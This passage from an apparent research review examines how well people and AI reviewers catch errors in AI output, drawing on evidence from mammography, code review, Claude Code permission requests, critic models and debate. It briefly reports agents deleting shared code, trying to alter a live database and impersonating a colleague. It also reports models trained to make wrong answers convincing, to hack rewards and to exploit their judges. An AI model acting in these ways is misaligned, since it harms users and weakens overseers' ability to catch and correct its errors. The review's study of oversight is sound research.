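| Danish programme | AI-assisted reading | 7.0 | 8.2 | Down 20.5% |
| AI-STREAM | Support for a single reader | 5.0 | 5.7 | No significant change |

Most of these gains are about one cancer per 1,000 women, even though the programmes used AI in very different ways. MASAI is the only randomised trial among them. When AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* covered its final analysis, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported results.

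The most obvious explanation is that the newer software is more accurate. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI made 0.12 false marks per mammogram, compared with 1.59 for the CAD program in an earlier British trial. When software marks only a few healthy women's mammograms, a radiologist has more reason to take each mark seriously and less work dismissing false ones.

The newer programs still make many mistakes. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, reviewed studies of AI reading mammograms without a human reader. At a high cut-off, Transpara wrongly flagged about 11 in every 100 women screened. In a Norwegian study in the review, it missed 212 of 957 cancers at that cut-off, including many that the original readers had also missed. Bad advice from better programs can still mislead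 readers, since Taib's readers found far fewer of the cancers that a modern AI had missed.

The procedure may also have helped, but not simply because radiologists looked at the mammogram first, since the instructions for older CAD also required that. MASAI also relied on instructions, whereas PRAIM enforced the order by withholding its alert until the reader had reached a judgment. PRAIM also showed the alert only when the program rated a case highly suspicious and the reader did not, so readers were spared marks on cases they had already judged suspicious. A less accurate program used this way would have raised many more false alerts or missed more cancers, so the benefits of accuracy and procedure are hard to separate even in principle.

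A third possibility is that Europe's use of double reading made the comparison more favourable to AI. European programmes already had consensus discussions to filter out false alarms, while most American radiologists had to deal with CAD's marks alone. AI that replaces a second reader is also useful if it merely matches that reader, whereas CAD in America had to improve on a single reader to be worth its cost.

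This probably explains why European programmes could cut their workload so much, but it doesn't explain the extra cancers. Two readers should be harder to outperform than one. In CADET II, one reader with CAD only matched two readers, whereas MASAI's readers with AI found 29% more cancers than double reading. AI-STREAM's comparison was closer to the American one because its radiologists read alone. Their detection rate rose by 13.8% with AI.

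These comparisons suggest that the software made the difference, but the studies were done years apart, in different countries, with different equipment and readers. Each newer study compared ordinary reading with the AI and a procedure for using it, so none can show how much of the gain came from the AI's accuracy and how much from the procedure. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found a gain of 13%, with a confidence interval from a loss of 17% to a gain of 55%. The review advises against using that figure because the three studies asked different questions.

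GEMINI came closest to isolating the effect of how the AI is used. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of using the same AI on the same women, and found that the best one depended on whether the priority was finding more cancers, reducing recalls or reducing work. But they ran only the extra check live and simulated the triage. In the simulations, they assumed that radiologists would read the same way regardless of the AI's output or how much work it saved them, so the results can't show whether human review gets better or worse.

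To separate these explanations, a trial would randomly assign mammograms to a weaker or a stronger program within the same procedure, and also to different procedures with the same program. Researchers would then have to follow the women long enough to count the cancers each program missed, and check how many of those the readers had caught.

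## Does review fail in the same way for AI-written text, code and agents' actions?

Mistakes in AI-written text, code and agents' actions are often harder to confirm than a missed cancer, and can be harder to spot. A long argument may have a false conclusion even when most of its statements are true. A program can work every time the reviewer tries it and still fail in a situation they didn't think of. An AI agent may delete a file or send a message before anyone checks the action. AI can also produce work faster than people can read it, and that work may rely on knowledge of the subject that the reviewer lacks.

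Some of these differences probably make people more willing to accept mistakes. Automation bias tends to be stronger when an AI's output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

### Checking answers on an unfamiliar subject

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI's answers to questions outside their knowledge. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

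In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants chose an answer on their own, asked a language model (GPT-3.5) about the question, and could then change their answers. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

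Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, which puts the catch rate at roughly 38%. To score 71% overall, they must also have gone wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right, so they introduced more errors than they fixed.

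Even 38% overstates participants' success, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Participants caught the model contradicting itself, or worked out the answer by combining its replies, in only 40 cases.

Being more suspicious would not have solved the problem. Treating all the participants as one reviewer gives a *d*′ of about 0.6, which means that right and wrong answers looked much alike to them. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, such a reviewer would make the fewest mistakes by accepting nearly everything. Across the 768 answers, that strategy would fix about 12 errors and introduce about 10.

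Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. When the model's original answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were right more often. This result is promising, but the analysis was unplanned. The chance of a £6 bonus made no clear difference, though the bonus was for questioning strategies that an AI could successfully imitate, not for correct answers.

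Reviewers in the second experiment had more time and better sources. Recchia's group hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

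The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. The list may have failed because many of its questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it. In the second wave, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, there was no clear difference.

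Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. This group was small and not randomly assigned, but the results fit the idea that seeing the AI's answers pulled people's scores towards the AI's own, helping the weakest participants and holding back the strongest.

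### Why research can make a wrong answer more convincing

After their online research, the freelancers were on average more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The freelancers may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims that had little to do with whether its conclusion was right.

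Suppose a wrong answer contains nine true statements and one false one, while a right answer contains ten true ones. A reviewer who starts 75% confident that an answer is right checks five of its statements at random and finds all five true. This result is certain if the answer is right and has a 50% chance if it is wrong, so the reviewer should now be about 86% confident. Careful checking will therefore increase confidence in some wrong answers.

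But it shouldn't do so on average. In the example, the reviewer finds the false statement in half of the wrong answers and should reject those. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests they gave too much weight to supporting evidence. They may have trusted the AI too much, or known too little about law or surgery to recognise which facts mattered.

Both experiments used AI answers that were wrong a quarter of the time. They show that people catch few errors on unfamiliar subjects, but not that people would catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors.

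### Doctors who received flawed advice

Experts can miss errors in text too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

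Doctors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

Doctors offered flawed advice still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases, assuming both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones. Some of these doctors were right without having spotted an error, because they never saw the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

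The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, as in Dratsch's experiment with radiologists. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped even though it did not prevent the problem. Half of the flawed set was wrong, so the trial gives little evidence about how doctors respond when errors are rare.

A trial with real patients gives a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received these assessments from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors, so the comparison can't show how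 often doctors caught its mistakes.

### When the AI is more skilled than its reviewer

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped American doctors diagnose written cases. The 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (recounted in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

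The doctors with access to the model evidently gained little from its advantage. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. Either way, they failed to use good output, as did Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who overruled an AI that was better than they were.

An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman's group was more encouraging, because people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People probably talked longer about harder questions, which could explain this. But the successful participants may also have simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That works only while people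 know things that the model doesn't, so the benefit should shrink as models improve.

A better model may also argue more convincingly for its mistakes. Recchia's group describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which an AI adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. This is some of the most direct evidence for a falling catch rate, because the advisers became more capable while their error rate stayed the same, although some of the judges were language models. In ordinary use, a stronger adviser would also be wrong less often, so the judges might still make fewer mistakes overall.

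Training can have a similar effect. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen's group found that training language models on human approval made their wrong answers more convincing to reviewers without making the models better at the tasks. Other experimental evidence is less direct. Digital Health Insights describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which people found AI-written medical answers more thorough and easier to understand than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. The participants didn't know who had written each answer, and they were rating the answers rather than looking for errors. Sánchez found no study of diagnosis that directly tested whether an AI's fluent language makes automation bias worse.

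### More code than reviewers can read

Software companies have a different problem, because AI can write code faster than people can review it. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per developer. The average rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

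Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the approximate numbers were:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
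| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew ninefold. Suppose a reviewer who comments catches half of the errors in a pull request, and one who doesn't comment catches a tenth. If errors are spread evenly, the share of errors that people catch would fall from about 25% to 15%, even though each kind of review is as good as before. The fall would be smaller if the company skipped human review mainly for safe changes.

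The study by He's group found no sign that reviewers approved AI-written code with little scrutiny. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones and took about 20% longer to approve them. AI-written code was also about as likely as other code to get a human review. These comparisons depend on how the company labelled AI-written code, and that code may have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure.

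By April 2026, most pull requests also got an automated AI review. Other companies may be adopting AI review for similar reasons. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume leads developers to use AI for review.

### Why few reversions do not prove that reviewers caught the errors

In the study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company. One might expect that share to rise if reviewers were letting many more bad changes through.

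That is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and they decide that undoing the whole change is the best solution. They may fix a small bug with another change instead, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. A faulty change also becomes harder to undo once other code depends on it.

Bug fixes increased faster than other work. By April 2026, AI use had raised bug-fix pull requests per developer to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He's group could not tell whether the extra fixes were for new AI-written code or older problems. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. This check would miss bugs that took longer to appear or that another developer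 fixed.

Counting every defect would give a better measure of remaining errors. To work out a catch rate, researchers would also need to know which errors were in the code before review.

Research on the quality of code written with AI has mixed results. He et al. cite a study of open-source projects in which the AI coding tool Cursor increased speed in the short term but made the code more complex in the long term. They also cite an experiment in which developers found code written with AI no harder to build on. Both studies concern the quality of the code, not the errors that reviewers missed.

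### What a 97% approval rate can and cannot show

AI agents can run commands as well as write code. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes made by agents that Anthropic's own staff were using, such as deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and trying to alter a live database.

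Anthropic reported in that article that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company interprets such high rates as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't show this, because most requests are harmless. If two of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who rejects both and 28 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%, and so does a user who approves both and rejects 30 harmless ones. The increase from 93% to 97% could mean either that users paid less attention or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

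Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a user who rejects a plan often just prefers another approach.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous.

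Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous requests as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A better agent would make these runs of harmless requests longer, so its users might catch a smaller share of its errors too. But the experiment did not compare better and worse agents. The catch rate might also have fallen because testers were getting tired, or because those who reached 50 requests were people who clicked quickly and may have been less careful from the start.

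The exact rates may not apply to ordinary work. Testers might have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, or less careful because they had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Still, the programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the study, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

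With catch rates this low, a further fall makes little difference to how many dangerous commands get through. When the catch rate drops from 17% to 5%, the share that users miss rises from 83% to 95%, an increase of about a seventh. If the agent also proposed 13% fewer dangerous commands, the number getting through would stay about the same.

### Do experienced users stop paying attention?

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

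Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If people who approve every step catch only 5% to 17% of dangerous commands, giving up those approvals loses little protection and frees up time for more useful work.

The figures could also mean that experienced users have become complacent and interrupt more because they no longer stop bad actions in advance. Users interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections only about a third of the time. They also interrupted because the agent was slow or because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who distrust it may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. The figures don't include the number of errors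 the agent made, so they can't show whether users caught a larger or smaller share.

The new strategy's success depends on how early users can recognise a problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, but the agents usually didn't act on it.

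People reading those records might have done better, since the records often contained the evidence. But they would have had to look for it before anything seemed wrong. Someone who checked only the latest steps could easily have missed it.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. A user who checked on it during that time would have seen an agent waiting for an answer. If the name change had required approval, the user could have stopped the mistake at the start, provided they read the request.

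## Can software check AI output where people cannot?

When people can't keep up with an AI's output, or don't know enough to judge it, another AI could help them check it. This works only if judging the help is easier than judging the work itself, an assumption made explicit in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Someone who would never find a bug in a long program may be able to confirm it once a model points to the faulty line. Computer-aided detection (CAD) was an early aid of this kind, and radiologists had to dismiss thousands of its false marks for every additional cancer it might have helped them find.

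### Critic models

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer, then lists possible faults in the answer. A person checks each one against the answer and decides whether to accept it.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find faults in short summaries, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that another worker had deliberately added. Reviewers found this flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. With help, they also reported more faults that weren't real, about 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2, but the share of their criticisms that was valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without).

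Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. If that pattern held in general, the models' criticism would keep helping people check their output as the models improved. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the pattern would hold, and their models seemed able to detect some flaws without being able to explain them.

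McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a language model to critique computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so they knew which bugs the model should find. The model caught substantially more of these bugs than paid human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

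The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Versions that reported more problems caught more real bugs but also raised more false ones, so the developers had to choose a balance. People who started from the critic's list caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. They mainly filtered the list, often deleting the critic's comments and less often adding their own.

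McAleese's group then ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic raised a problem, people who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers working without the critic gave answers rated flawless such a low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had found something to criticise. Still, the results suggest that people had approved a fair number of faulty answers.

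A critic's false alarms matter more as the AI it checks gets better. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. For 10,000 outputs, the results would be:

| AI error rate | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

With the best AI, a person has to dismiss about 62 false flags for each correct one, even though the critic is as good as before. For 46% of its flags to still be correct, the critic would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of correct outputs, down from 5%.

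The flags could still help with the prevalence effect. When 1% of outputs are wrong, someone who reads only the flagged ones will encounter an error in one of every seven instead of one of every 100, so they have reason to object on weaker evidence. But nobody would then read the 20 wrong outputs that the critic failed to flag.

### Debate between two models

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. If one model defends a false answer, its equally capable opponent can point out the weak step, so the judge can concentrate on the disputed point instead of checking everything. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

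In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate between AIs on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Each participant chose between a true claim and a false one. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one claim, in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The share of people who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the claims, and accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

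This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the debate group had only about 90 people and they started below the 50% that guessing would produce. Their score would tend to rise even if the debate just made some of them change their answers at random. With so few people, chance could also explain why they finished above 50%, or above the comparison group. But another group that read the same kind of debate went from 52% to 63%, which is harder to explain by guessing. Those people then discussed the question with each other, which made no difference.

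*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had a similar result for claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose by 6.9% with a debate and fell by 1.3% with one-sided advice. The two studies suggest that hearing both sides helps, though the gains are modest.

Debate might also make persuasive AI less dangerous. In the experiments by Khan's group, stronger advisers arguing alone made judges less accurate. But according to Carro and colleagues, the same group found that judges became more accurate when debaters argued both sides and the researchers optimised them for persuasiveness. These debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, so part of the benefit may have come from their quotations.

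An AI judge would be much cheaper than a person, but results with AI judges are mixed. In the study by Carro's group, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model solved coding problems or logic puzzles and the weaker one judged the answers. A copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer.

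In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. One of these gains was only seven points with simpler instructions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the answer for itself much less often once a critic had commented. People also check less when they share the job with a partner.

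Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and longer arguments added nothing measurable, so a single criticism may help as much as a full debate with fewer resources. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding suggests testing whether a critic recognises errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks what the critic says, before relying on the critic.

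Researchers also use debate to train models, by rewarding the side that convinces the judge. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that this makes models less likely to learn to earn rewards without doing the task properly. They also mention an experiment in which models trained this way learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. All of these methods may become less effective as AI improves. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger.

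### Do AI reviewers have the same weaknesses as people?

Software doesn't get tired, but an AI model can still check more or less carefully depending on what someone says about the work. Lijo tested this with a Claude model that reviewed short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and could look up lines in the companies' accounts. It was instructed to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

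When Lijo stated the true error rate, the model almost always checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none of the nine figures in three quarters of its reviews. At 10% or more, it always checked all nine.

Lijo then had the model review 40 briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, and told it that the drafter's error rate was 3%, when it was actually 30%. The model made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average and caught three of the 12 errors, compared with all 12 when it was given the true rate. When Lijo also warned it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, it still caught only five. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

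The catch rate fell here because the model followed the costs in its instructions. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. This is easier to fix than boredom or overconfidence, because whoever runs the reviewer can tell it to check everything or not tell it the error rate. In a separate test where Lijo said nothing about the drafter, the model checked every line of all 20 briefs. But the briefs with low error rates contained almost no errors, so the experiment can't show whether an AI that does check misses more errors when they are rare.

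AI reviewers may also trust other software too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from a program that analyses code. They falsified some of the notes, either by listing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or by listing an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the accompanying notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. In a follow-up, false assurances lowered the results of four of seven models by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. People watching automated displays also miss more when the automation fails to raise an alarm than when it raises a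 false one.

The models could often have spotted the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check each note in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. On a new set of code, giving it the results of this check before the review raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and could be due to chance.

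Rewording the instructions had seemed to work even better at first, with a gain of 18 points. On new code the gain shrank to about eight points, which could be due to chance. Researchers can easily try dozens of wordings, so the best one in a single experiment will often look better than it is.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with a record of how another AI had supposedly checked each requirement. The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whether or not they saw a detailed record.

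Detailed records made the models wrongly reject more correct recommendations, 60% compared with 39% when they had no record. One Qwen model's rate rose from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate record, while the rates of two Anthropic models changed little. Many of these rejections happened because the evidence consisted of customer reviews that did not name the restaurant. Adding the names cut wrongful rejections by up to 32 percentage points, but three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations when the record was longer.

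This fault would do much more harm with a more accurate AI. In Chen's experiment, a detailed record led reviewers to reject about 15 more correct recommendations for each extra error they caught. If only 1% of the recommendations had been wrong and the reviewers had behaved the same way, the figure would have been nearly 1,500.

False assurances lowered error detection in the code experiment, but false claims of checking did not lower it in the restaurant experiment. The most likely reason is that the restaurant reviewers could always see the evidence of the error, whereas testing a claim about code takes several steps of reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not test hidden errors.

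### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the author

An AI reviewer can check every line and still approve a mistake it would have made itself. Two people can also miss some of the same mistakes, but they rarely have as much in common as two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the same text.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. So the measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

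similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel's group refined this formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the probability each model gave to each answer.

They then had nine models judge the answers of many others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

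Correlated mistakes can greatly weaken one model's review of another. Suppose the reviewing model solves each yes-or-no problem itself and objects if its answer differs from the author model's. If both models have an error rate of *m*, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, the reviewer misses a share *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*) of the author model's errors.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation between mistakes | Share of errors the reviewer misses | Errors missed in 10,000 outputs |
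|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 25 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 53% | 263 |
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 51% | 51 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 80% | 80 |

Once both models are very accurate, the share of errors the reviewer misses almost equals the correlation between the two models' errors. If that correlation rises as models improve, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors, although fewer errors may get through in total. The reviewer will also object to as many correct outputs as wrong ones, because the two models are equally accurate, and someone still has to settle each disagreement.

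Real reviewers may do better than this, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders's model helped people find more faults in summaries it had written itself. Using a mixture of models may also help. In Carro's study, panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64% accuracy when they discussed a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the mix of models may not fully explain the gain.

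A related problem is that a model checking AI output may have the same taste as the model that produced it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. The group's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model with this preference might approve weak AI work or undo a human reviewer's improvements. This differs somewhat from missing a factual error, since two judges can disagree about a design without either having overlooked anything.

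### Checking proofs with Lean

Some software avoids these problems because it doesn't have to judge whether an answer looks right. Lean, for example, is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program then applies fixed rules to test whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

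Lean applies the same rules to the millionth step as to the first, so it catches invalid steps equally well whether they are common or rare, and whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof. A bug in the core program could let a false proof through, but the core is small enough for experts to examine closely.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof-checking software Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

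People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list, and asks an AI to prove that the program's output is always in order. A program that throws away the list and returns an empty one passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The proof is valid, but the company forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

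Such a requirement may take a few lines, while the proof takes thousands, so the reviewer has far less to read. But a missing condition is easy to overlook, and if an AI also writes the formal requirements and nearly always gets them right, reviewers may stop reading them carefully. It helps to test a requirement on simple cases, such as whether a useless program would satisfy it.

Formal checking also requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Mathematicians have one for proofs, and engineers can write one for some software, but nobody has one for a fair summary or a suspicious mammogram. Software can still check parts of such work exactly. Lijo scored the financial briefs with an ordinary program that compared every figure with the companies' accounts. A firm with the same data could run that program on every brief and ask people to judge only what it can't check, such as whether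 the brief includes the right figures.

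## Which changes to the review procedure help reviewers catch errors?

Employers can change when reviewers see the AI's answer, what they know about its faults, what they get paid for and which cases they review. A good change helps reviewers catch more errors without making them overturn many more correct outputs.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first often base their judgment on it. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit, such as a checklist, a pause, or a rule that people must answer before they see the AI's suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

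*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

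| | Meals the AI got wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| AI's suggestion with a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps restored less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. The three steps did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting.

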